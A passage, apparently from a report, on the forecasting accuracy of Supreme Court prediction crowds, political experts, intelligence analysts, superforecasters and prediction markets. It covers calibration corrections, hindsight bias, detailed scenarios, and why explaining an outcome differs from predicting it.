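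The best method also required five past cases. It then took the 22 highest-ranked players and reduced their weight by about 10% with each step down the ranking, so the 22nd player counted for about an eighth as much as the first. Katz and colleagues found that this exact formula wasn't necessary. Groups of about ten players who had each predicted at least ten cases also did well, and accuracy declined gradually as the settings moved away from these, for instance by admitting more players.

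The 80.8% figure is inflated because the researchers identified the best method only after seeing the results of all of them. A forecaster in 2011 would not have known which one to choose. The average method is a fairer guide, and it was right about 74% of the time, 9.5 percentage points more often than a rule of always predicting reversal. Only eight of the 277,201 methods failed to beat that rule. Each of those eight followed only two players, who often disagreed and left no majority.

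These results support choosing forecasters by their records. The 2002 Project chose its experts by their credentials, and they did worse than the base rate. Anyone could play FantasySCOTUS, and its predictions became useful once the researchers gave more weight to players with good records. The data don't show that lawyers are worse forecasters than other people, since some of the best players may have been lawyers.

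The FantasySCOTUS crowd correctly predicted 42 of 55 cases (76%) in the term that began in October 2024, down from 83% the term before, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, puts the crowd's accuracy on individual votes that term at 80%. Stiglitz adds that human crowds have consistently beaten algorithms, though a newer AI model that Stiglitz built got 82% of the same term's cases right. As in 2002, the 76% is hard to judge without knowing how often the Court reversed. It would be impressive if the Court reversed in 63% of cases, but no better than always predicting reversal in a term like those of the late 1990s.

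The winner that term, Kirill Muzyka, was a master's student in political science from St Petersburg with no legal training. Muzyka earned 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, so he predicted 484 of 495 votes (98%) correctly. In a 2026 post for The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito*, Blackman recalled that the best players used to predict up to 85% of cases. Muzyka's score is so far above the usual level that it would be worth seeing whether he can repeat it. Blackman also thought the Court had become easier to predict because new appointments had left fewer votes in doubt.

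Muzyka relied mainly on oral argument, listening for friendly questions that help a lawyer make a point. The 2002 experts and model had to predict before oral argument, while FantasySCOTUS players can change their predictions until the Court decides. Some of the crowd's advantage over the 2002 experts may therefore come from having more information. Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, also predicted some 2002-term cases after hearing the arguments. Of the 16 predictions Epstein counted, 12 were right, two were wrong and two were partly right. Greenhouse did far better than the expert panel, but she could choose which cases to predict, and always predicting reversal would have done nearly as well.

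The share of a crowd that predicts reversal isn't the probability of reversal. If every player thinks a reversal is 60% likely, they will all answer "reverse", and the crowd will be unanimous even though none of them thinks reversal is close to certain. With a long enough record, a researcher could check how often the Court reverses when 80% of the players expect it to, and convert the share into a probability. Blackman and Carpenter attached confidence levels such as 90% or 99% to the crowd's predictions in 2011, but a score of 11 out of 14 isn't enough to tell whether those levels were accurate.

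It is simpler to ask people for probabilities directly. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, run with *The Economist*, invited the public to give them for some of the term's most consequential cases.

### The market on the tariff case

Prediction markets also produce probabilities. In 2025, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet more than $10 million on the outcome of one Supreme Court case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The Court had to decide whether an emergency powers law that lets the president "regulate" imports also allows the president to impose sweeping tariffs.

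From early September until the end of October, Polymarket's probability of a government win stayed between about 40% and 50%, barely moving when the two sides filed their written arguments. It was about 40% on the morning of 5 November, just before oral argument, fell to 18% while the government's lawyer was still speaking, and later settled near 25%. In early 2026 it rose to the mid-30s before falling again. The government lost in February, when the Court ruled that the law did not authorise the tariffs.

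The traders clearly thought they had learned something from the argument, and the new price was closer to the result. The price before the argument has a Brier score of 0.16, and a price of 25% has a score of 0.06. But the score depends on when the price was recorded. A price of 18% would have scored 0.03, and a price of 35%, from several weeks later, would have scored 0.12.

One case can't show that the market was well calibrated, or that the many commentators who had expected the government to lose were. The government's loss is consistent with a 25% chance of it winning, but also with a 5% or 40% chance, since a loss is the more likely outcome under all three.

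The result is only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one trader gave the government a 25% chance of winning and another gave it a 40% chance. They then gave a loss probabilities of 75% and 60%, so the government's loss favoured the first trader by a ratio of 75 to 60, or 1.25 to 1. Someone who had thought both traders equally likely to be right should now give the first one a 56% chance of being right, up from 50%.

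The commentators are even harder to assess, because few gave a probability. Some wrote that the conservative justices had sounded sceptical of the government, and others thought the government might still win.

Confidence based on oral arguments isn't always justified either. Legalytics, a newsletter that analyses the Court's decisions, describes a case about police use of cellphone-location records in which the questioning had seemed to suggest that the Court would let the police keep using the warrants at issue. The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, which one account called "somewhat surprising". Oral argument was a better guide to the outcome in the tariff case, so neither case alone shows how reliable it is.

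To test a market's calibration, a researcher would need to record its prices at a fixed point, such as the day after oral argument, for many cases. If a calibrated market gave the government a 25% chance in each of 40 unrelated cases, the government should win about ten, though chance alone could easily produce between five and 15 wins. The researcher would also need to include obscure cases, because traders prefer famous ones, which may be easier to predict. Muzyka found technical disputes about the wording of statutes harder than high-profile constitutional cases. Stiglitz's model was right about 90% of the decisions issued in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings. A market that did well on such rulings might do much worse on a dispute about the wording of an AI statute.

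## How well do policy analysts predict political and institutional decisions?

Courts decide cases regularly, and most rulings have one of two outcomes, but policy analysts forecast less regular events, such as whether a government will survive or a country will break up. Researchers have scored tens of thousands of these forecasts, nearly all about geopolitics and economics rather than AI. The results vary widely. Experts in the best-known study barely beat random guessing, while a group of Canadian intelligence analysts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 94% of their forecasts.

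### Tetlock's twenty-year study

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from 284 political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2017; first published in 2005) compares their accuracy with that of well-informed lay people and of simple extrapolation from current trends.

The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes. The outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and seven points for the middle range meant a 70% probability. The experts answered about 28,000 questions. Some accounts give 82,361 predictions, probably because they count the three probabilities separately.

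Tetlock compared the experts with a chimpanzee throwing darts, meaning random guesses that give each outcome a one-in-three chance. The average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. More sophisticated statistical models did far better than all three. About 15% of the events that the experts said had little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner.

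Undergraduates at Berkeley did much worse than the experts, so some knowledge did help. But experts predicted no better in their own field than outside it, and years of experience made no difference. Gardner and Tetlock suggested in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that attentive readers of a good newspaper get most of the benefit of knowledge. They put the additional value of doctorates and professorships at "disconcertingly close to zero".

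Experts' style of reasoning predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to every subject and often called events certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many ideas and looked for evidence on both sides. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, and they also learned more from surprises. Tetlock used the odds experts gave in advance to calculate how much an unexpected result should change their beliefs. Foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%.

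The foxes' advantage was modest. They beat random guessing but only sometimes beat extrapolation, and never by much. They also did badly at breaking a question into scenarios, which policy analysts often do. Tetlock asked experts about the chance that Canada would break up, and then about many detailed paths by which it might or might not do so. Probabilities for the full set of paths should add up to 100%, but the experts' totals averaged 158%, and the foxes' totals averaged 209%. Each scenario seems plausible once described, and foxes are good at imagining scenarios. When the foxes scaled their answers back to 100%, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs.

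Tetlock's study may have understated how well experts can forecast. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have scored well. The experts also answered by survey, probably without much research. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, acknowledge that the study wasn't designed to get the best out of people. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to persuade wary professionals to take part, so nobody's reputation depended on the answers.

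### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that fifteen analysts made as part of their jobs covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Between 2005 and 2011, the internal versions of the analysts' reports gave the probability of each forecast as a number out of ten. For example, one report gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Two outside experts judged whether the events had happened, which left 1,514 usable forecasts.

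The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall frequency of events. Their discrimination was 0.182, so they removed about three quarters of the uncertainty, compared with about a fifth for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Their calibration error was 0.016. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, and junior analysts about 91%. This doesn't prove that experience improves judgement, since poor forecasters may leave before becoming senior.

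The calibration error came mostly from underconfidence. On average, the analysts' probabilities were about eight percentage points too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes corrected this by converting each probability to odds and raising the odds to the power of 2.2. A forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) then becomes about 92% (odds of about 11 to 1). The correction cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. However, they chose the power that best fit these same forecasts, and they advised other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own records.

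*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) says that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are.

### Why the two studies disagree

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the Canadian results but doubted that they could be compared directly with Tetlock's older study. They point out that the worst forecasts in that study were long-term, often looking five years ahead or more. In the Canadian data, 96% of forecasts covered less than a year.

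The Canadian analysts also had to defend their forecasts. A manager reviewed each one, and the analyst usually consulted other experts and officials while drafting, so a published forecast was closer to a group judgement than to one person's opinion. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability explains the underconfidence. The analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers, where a confident mistake would be most embarrassing.

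It is harder to tell how difficult the questions were. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a squared error of 0 or 0.01, which means the probability was within ten percentage points of the right answer. The analysts may have been very skilled, or many of the questions may have been easy. Experts rated 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but only after the events, when an outcome can seem more predictable than it was. Tetlock and Mellers also ask what these forecasts were harder than.

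The uncertainty of 0.240 doesn't answer this objection. It shows that the predicted events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time, but questions with that split can still be easy. Suppose half of an analyst's statements are that a secure government will survive the next six months, and the other half are that a different secure government will fall. About half the statements will come true, yet almost anyone could forecast which ones.

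A follow-up paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 more forecasts, of which the researchers could code 2,013. These used words such as "likely", which the researchers converted to numbers. The forecasts again had very good calibration and discrimination, and were again underconfident. The analysts did as well on key judgements, the main conclusions of a report, as on other forecasts. Mandel and Barnes take this as evidence against the easy-question explanation, although important questions can also be easy.

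The Canadian analysts also had the advantage of some choice over what to predict and how precisely, while Tetlock's experts had to answer the questions he gave them. About 16% of the forecasts in the first study had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of those with numbers were too vague to score clearly. Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving these out had made the analysts look more accurate. Treating the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised the Brier score to only 0.097, and giving partial credit for the ambiguous outcomes raised it to 0.090. These checks can't account for questions the analysts chose not to address.

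### A survey of national security officials

A much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), found severe overconfidence among people with similar jobs. Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States between 2015 and 2023. About three quarters were serving military officers and the rest were civilians, such as diplomats and intelligence staff. The officials came from more than 40 countries and made 63,130 judgements. In most cohorts over 90% of those invited took part, so the results don't come only from people who enjoy forecasting.

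Each official gave the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only about 2,500 judgements were forecasts. The officials were even more overconfident on these, although those questions may have been harder.

When officials said 90%, they were right 57% of the time. Even when they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They did know something, because statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their extreme numbers cancelled out the benefit. Friedman compares them with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who took one of the same surveys,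 and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team:

| Group | Share true when they said 80% | Share true when they said 95% |
|---|---|---|
| National security officials | 55% | 62% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 55% | 55% |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 75% | 85% |

The volunteers answered different questions, so only the first two rows are closely comparable. Those rows suggest that a career in national security did little to improve calibration on these surveys.

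Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman gave some of them a statement, such as that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and gave others the opposite statement. The average probabilities for the two should add up to about 100%, but over 280 questions they added up to 110%. A similar bias would make experts overrate a bill's chances when asked whether it will pass and underrate them when asked whether it will fail.

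About two minutes of training improved officials' scores. Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and saw a graph of the results. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't get the training. About 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities, so the training corrected some of the officials' overconfidence without making them much better at telling true statements from false ones. Even the trained group scored worse than 0.25. Friedman couldn't test whether the effect lasted because each official took only one survey.

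Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone, while the Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions and had managers checking their work. Friedman suggests that an organisation may correct people's natural overconfidence, and even overcorrect it. Nobody has tested this by putting the same people through both procedures. If so, the same policy experts could be overconfident in a quick poll and too cautious in a carefully reviewed report, and a client couldn't apply one standard correction to both.

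### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament to find better forecasting methods. Five research teams recruited their own forecasters and competed on the same questions over four years. Most questions were about events a month to a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability was between 10% and 90%. This should have excluded many of the easy questions that may have helped the Canadian analysts.

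Tetlock and Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone, work in teams or trade in a prediction market. Some, also chosen at random, received training. This let the researchers separate the effects of these methods from the abilities of the people using them. The Project's best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%.

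Each year the Project also picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them together in small teams. Tetlock and colleagues report that the superforecasters' scores didn't slip back towards the average the next year, as they should have if these people had only been lucky. This is good evidence that some people have lasting skill at forecasting politics. It doesn't show how much of their advantage came from individual skill, because they also had talented teammates and the encouragement of a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues say they had not yet tested how well ordinary forecasters would do with the same title.

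### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret information. Many people have since repeated this as a victory for talented amateurs over experts. The claim goes further than the published evidence, according to technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. (The first two names are forum usernames, and Arb is a research consultancy.)

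The main evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the IARPA programme, and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market open only to US intelligence analysts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. But that method pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. When technicalities and colleagues compared the analysts' market with the Project's own prediction market, which is a closer match, they found the two about equally accurate. A plain average of the Project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

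Goldstein's team also picked the best of about 20 methods after seeing the results. This probably didn't matter much, since several others were within 2% of it. A larger problem is that the analysts may have been forecasting outside their expertise. A forum user commenting on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

Two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Project, have since acknowledged that imprecise wording on its website added to the confusion. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, say they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, and they don't know what Ignatius saw. It can't have been Goldstein's final results, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column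 appeared. In the tournament's fourth year, the Project ran a market for superforecasters only, and it was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts a year earlier. That is indirect evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts, but the two groups never competed on the same questions in the same kind of market.

Another dispute involves the analysts' market. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared it with 41 written intelligence reports. The reports mostly gave their forecasts in words, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probability that each one implied. The market's Brier score was 0.188, against 0.252 for the estimates from the reports, so the market seemed clearly better.

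Mandel (2019) objected in *Too soon to tell* that the study may have measured the readers' accuracy more than the reports'. The five analysts who read the reports had first given their own forecasts, which scored 0.194, about as good as the market. Analysts who forecast better themselves also attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports. The reports may have been useful, since the analysts' own forecasts improved to 0.150 after reading them, though by then they had also learned of later events. A client who turns a legal memo's wording into a number would add errors in the same way.

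### Experts and superforecasters on technology

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters with subject experts on the same questions about threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart. This gap is small compared with the usual differences between individuals and could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

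Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This matches Tetlock's result from decades earlier, but many questions favored the rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

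These results are weak evidence of how well policy analysts predict institutional decisions. Most of the questions were about technical subjects, such as the cost of hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air and AI systems' test scores, and the experts were people who knew about those subjects.

Subject knowledge seems to have helped in forecasting AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three others about AI tests, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were badly surprised. Four questions about one fast-moving technology aren't enough to show that experts are generally better forecasters, but they do show that a good record in geopolitics doesn't guarantee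 accuracy on AI.

### Political prediction markets

Market prices are an imperfect yardstick for experts because they can be badly calibrated, although they are public and cover many political events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Political prices were too close to 50%, so favourites won more often than their prices implied and outsiders won less often.

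Le measured this with a statistical model of how outcomes depend on prices. If p is the price and P is the probability that the event happens, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

The number a captures any general lean towards "yes" or "no". If a is zero, the model raises the odds to the power b, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. A market with b = 1 is well calibrated, and a higher b means that its prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts, b averaged 1.64 on Kalshi and 1.31 on Polymarket. With a set to zero, those averages imply these probabilities:

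| Market price | Implied probability, Kalshi | Implied probability, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 63% |
| 70% | 80% | 75% |
| 80% | 91% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% |

The error on Kalshi was larger for contracts more than two days from their end, where b reached 1.83. Le suggests the error may arise because confident supporters of opposing sides place large bets that cancel each other out. Large political trades on Kalshi did take place at more compressed prices than small ones, but there was no clear difference on Polymarket.

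Prices can be poorly calibrated and still be informative. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 Polymarket contracts, also found prices too close to 50%, with an average b of 1.112 across all subjects. But prices on politics improved on a simple benchmark more than prices on any other subject, and traders were good at telling likely political events from unlikely ones.

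Le's estimates may not apply to every political contract. Le treats each trade as an observation, so a presidential election with millions of trades counts for far more than an obscure bill. On the evening of the 2024 US presidential election, the eventual winner was trading at 62 cents. Every trade at that price counts as evidence that 62% was too low, although they all concern a single event. The Princeton thesis addressed this by grouping related contracts. Its main finding still held, but the uncertainty grew, and the bias was no longer statistically clear for two of the time periods it examined.

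Anyone comparing experts with a market should therefore allow for this bias. Le's figures suggest that when a Kalshi contract trades at 70%, the true probability is about 80%. An expert who says 80% would then look overconfident beside the market despite being about right. An expert could also beat the market without knowing anything new, by moving its prices away from 50%, but the gain would be small. If the true probability is 80%, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 80%. At Kalshi's average b, the gain never exceeds about 0.012. An expert who beats the market by 0.05 over many questions must be doing more than correcting this bias.

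The correction is least certain for contracts on AI laws, which are the most relevant here. Le's average correction for political contracts on Polymarket would lower that exchange's April 2026 price for a US AI safety law from 27% to about 21%. But that average covers elections as well as government policy, and very little money backed the AI contract's price. Nobody has yet measured whether contracts on AI laws have the same bias.

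## Why can experts explain an outcome well and still predict it badly?

The Minnesota case over AI tools that make fake nude images raises three separate questions: whether the First Amendment allows the state's ban, why the court refused to suspend it, and how probable that refusal was on the day xAI asked for the suspension. A lawyer could have been right about the First Amendment and still mispredicted the ruling, because it depended largely on xAI's delay in suing. A lawyer who can explain the ruling today might have given it a 30% chance in advance.

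Lawyers have long treated explanation and prediction as a single job. In his 1897 essay *The Path of the Law*, Holmes argued that people pay lawyers because courts can call on the force of the state, and people want to know when that force will be used against them. He imagined a "bad man" who has no interest in right and wrong but wants to stay out of jail. This man doesn't care which principles the law can be derived from. He wants "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", which Holmes said was all he meant by "law".

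Holmes also saw why lawyers might predict badly. They are trained in logic, which satisfies a longing for certainty, but "You can give any conclusion a logical form." If both sides of a case can produce a valid argument, the quality of one side's argument is a weak guide to who will win. Lawyers also learn to ignore facts that make no legal difference, such as the white hat a client wore while making a contract, in Holmes's example. Some of these facts can still help predict a ruling. In the 2002 Supreme Court Forecasting Project, most of the experts considered the parties' identities unimportant, but the statistical model used that information.

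### What the 2002 contest tested

Martin and colleagues, who ran the Project, held that the best test of an explanation is whether it predicts future events. Scholars had rarely applied that test to the Supreme Court. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) still criticized nearly all models of the Court for only explaining cases already decided. Judged by prediction, the experts' explanations did badly in 2002, since the model predicted the winner more often than the experts did.

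The political scientist Gregory Caldeira was not surprised by the experts' errors. According to Epstein, he pointed to a long line of research in which human judges did "worse than almost any regression equation", and expected that people with less expertise would have made fewer errors. He thought novices might pay more attention to information that conflicts with their legal and political commitments. The Project didn't test whether novices predict better, and Tetlock's study of political forecasts is evidence that they don't, because its undergraduates did much worse than its experts.

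Sherry, one of the Project's experts, wrote *What's Law Got to Do With It?* (2004). Sherry predicted three cases and got them all wrong, as did every other expert assigned to them, while the model got all three right. One possible reason was wishful thinking. Three experts predicted that the Court would strike down an extension of copyright terms, but the Court upheld it 7–2. Sherry suggested that copyright specialists thought the law so flawed that they expected the justices to agree.

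Sherry also doubted that the contest measured what it seemed to measure. Someone had to classify each case before the model could predict it, and when a second coder reclassified about 34 cases, 16 got a different code. Some cases were hard to label liberal or conservative, such as one in which the Court threw out a criminal conviction because a judge from the Mariana Islands had sat on the appeals panel. The term may also have been unusual, since for the first time in nine years the liberal justices won more of the close cases than the conservatives did.

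Martin and colleagues also acknowledged that lawyers often care as much about the legal rule a case produces as about who wins. A professor who foresaw the Court's reasoning but misjudged one justice's vote could score no better than someone who understood nothing about the case.

The model had the opposite weakness of making predictions that nobody could explain. When a lower court had ruled in a conservative direction, the model's prediction for Justice O'Connor depended next on which appeals court the case came from. It predicted that she would uphold conservative rulings from the Second, Third, DC and Federal Circuits. Sherry could find nothing these courts had in common, and Martin and colleagues themselves warned against treating the pattern as causal. The model's success therefore doesn't show that politics explains the Court's decisions.

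Martin and colleagues' principle is too strong when applied to single cases. A correct explanation may imply only that a ruling had a 60% chance, in which case a wrong prediction doesn't refute it. But if an expert's explanations don't improve predictions over many cases, a client has no reason to trust forecasts based on them.

### Hindsight

People usually explain an event after they know how it turned out. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how this knowledge changes people's sense of what was likely. In one experiment, 100 students in Jerusalem read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. The other four groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened, but this sentence was true only for the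 group told that the British had won.

| Outcome | Probability from students told no outcome | Probability from students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons between students who were told an outcome and students who weren't, using a war between the British and the Gurkhas, a near-riot in Atlanta and two people in therapy. Students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome they were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those told that the British had won put more weight on the caution British officers had learned from early defeats than did those told that the Gurkhas had won.

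People may be right to raise the probability after learning that the Gurkhas won, because the result is evidence about how such wars go. Fischhoff's second experiment is better evidence of an error. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

Attempts to replicate these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists three attempts, two of which failed. The successful one, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* also found a clear effect, with average probabilities of 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. But people who had first answered in hindsight were able to correct for what they knew. When asked to set the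 outcome aside, they lowered their estimates from 59% to 49%.

*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that the effect depends on how researchers measure it. Participants remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, the same kind of memory error that the litigators made when they misremembered their original goals. But participants also rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened.

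None of these experiments tested AI policy experts, but such experts learn about past events in ways that encourage hindsight bias. A published ruling gives the court's reasons, and an article about a failed bill mostly covers what went wrong. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* attributes the bias partly to causal reasoning, because people looking for an event's cause focus on the facts that fit the outcome and give little weight to the rest. An analyst explaining why a bill failed may recall the industry's opposition and forget the bills that passed despite similar opposition.

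Hindsight can also make the next forecast overconfident, because an expert who sees past rulings as predictable will expect future ones to be predictable too. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that, in the extreme, seeing the past as free of surprises could lead to many surprises in the future.

### Detailed scenarios

Detail makes a story about the future more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

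An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone, because every future with both includes a suspension. But the forecasters' average estimate was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. They made a smaller error of the same kind about oil, giving a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

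Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have made some forecasters think of a route to a diplomatic break that they had not considered. In that case, their higher estimate was reasonable, and the other group's was too low because they had overlooked that route. Either way, the estimates depended on whether someone had given the forecasters a story.

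Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious AI accident next year, a 40% chance that Congress would pass an AI safety law after an accident, and a 3% chance that it would pass the law without one. The probability of an accident followed by a law is 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, and the probability of a law by any route is 4% + 0.9 × 3% = 6.7%. An analyst who has just described the accident and the outcry may have the 40% in mind when asked how likely an accident followed by a law is, and answer 15% or 20%.

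Tversky and Kahneman noted that a lawyer who fills in a missing motive can make a case more coherent, but the added detail can only make the case less probable. Lawyers are trained to produce this kind of coherence. They also tend to judge an outcome more probable when someone lists its possible forms separately. Tetlock's experts made a similar error with their scenarios for the break-up of Canada.

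### Believing what one has explained

Explaining how something could happen tends to make people think it more likely, even without added detail. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. According to Tešić and Hahn, research has consistently found that explaining something raises confidence in it.

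Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in 1991 and proposed that, to explain how a hypothesis could be true, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence. In his account, while they do this they search for supporting facts, read ambiguous ones in its favour, and neglect the alternatives. Some of the resulting confidence remains when they stop assuming the hypothesis.

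This could partly explain why ten minutes of arguing for one side biased Spamann's law students, though the experiment doesn't separate it from other causes. It also suggests that a lawyer who spends a week writing a memo on how a court could strike down an AI statute may then overestimate the probability that the court will do so.

The survey of American litigators is evidence that explaining an outcome does not make it seem much likelier to practising lawyers. Lawyers who had to say why they might miss their goals did not, on average, become less confident. They had probably thought about their cases for months, so a few minutes of explanation may have added little. Explaining may have a stronger effect when an expert first looks at a new bill.

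### Real causes that predict little

An expert could avoid all these biases, identify a real cause and still forecast only slightly better than someone unaware of that cause. Suppose that having a committee chair as a sponsor doubles a state AI bill's odds of passage, and that researchers have records of 2,200 of these bills. Of the 1,100 bills with such a sponsor, 200 pass and 900 fail, so the odds are 2 to 9. Of the 1,100 without one, 110 pass and 990 fail, so the odds are 1 to 9.

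With this many bills, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a million times. People explaining why a bill passed would also often cite its sponsor, because 65% of the bills that passed were sponsored by a chair. But a forecaster has to start from the sponsor and estimate whether the bill will pass, and 82% of the bills sponsored by a chair failed.

The Brier score shows how little the knowledge is worth. A forecaster who ignores sponsors gives every bill the overall rate of passage, which is 310/2,200 or 14.1%, and scores

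0.141 × 0.859 = 0.1211

A forecaster who knows about sponsors gives one group of bills an 18.2% chance of passing and the other 10%. Each figure is 4.1 percentage points from the overall rate, so discrimination is 0.041² = 0.0017 and the score falls to 0.1194. Knowing a cause that doubles the odds improves the score by 1.4%. The gain is larger when the overall chance of passage is close to 50%, but even then such a factor, present in half of the bills, would improve the score by only about 3%.

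Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke found the same problem in research on civil war. In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (2010), they examined two influential statistical models of why civil wars begin. When they counted any probability above 50% as a prediction of war, one model predicted none of the outbreaks in the data used to build it, and the other predicted very few. That is a harsh test for rare events, because even a perfectly calibrated model might never give a probability above 50%. But they also removed the models' factors one at a time, and found that some of the most statistically significant ones made almost no difference to how well the model distinguished war from peace.

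A forecaster can even do better by ignoring a real cause. Galit Shmueli explains why in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). The expected error of a statistical forecast has three parts:

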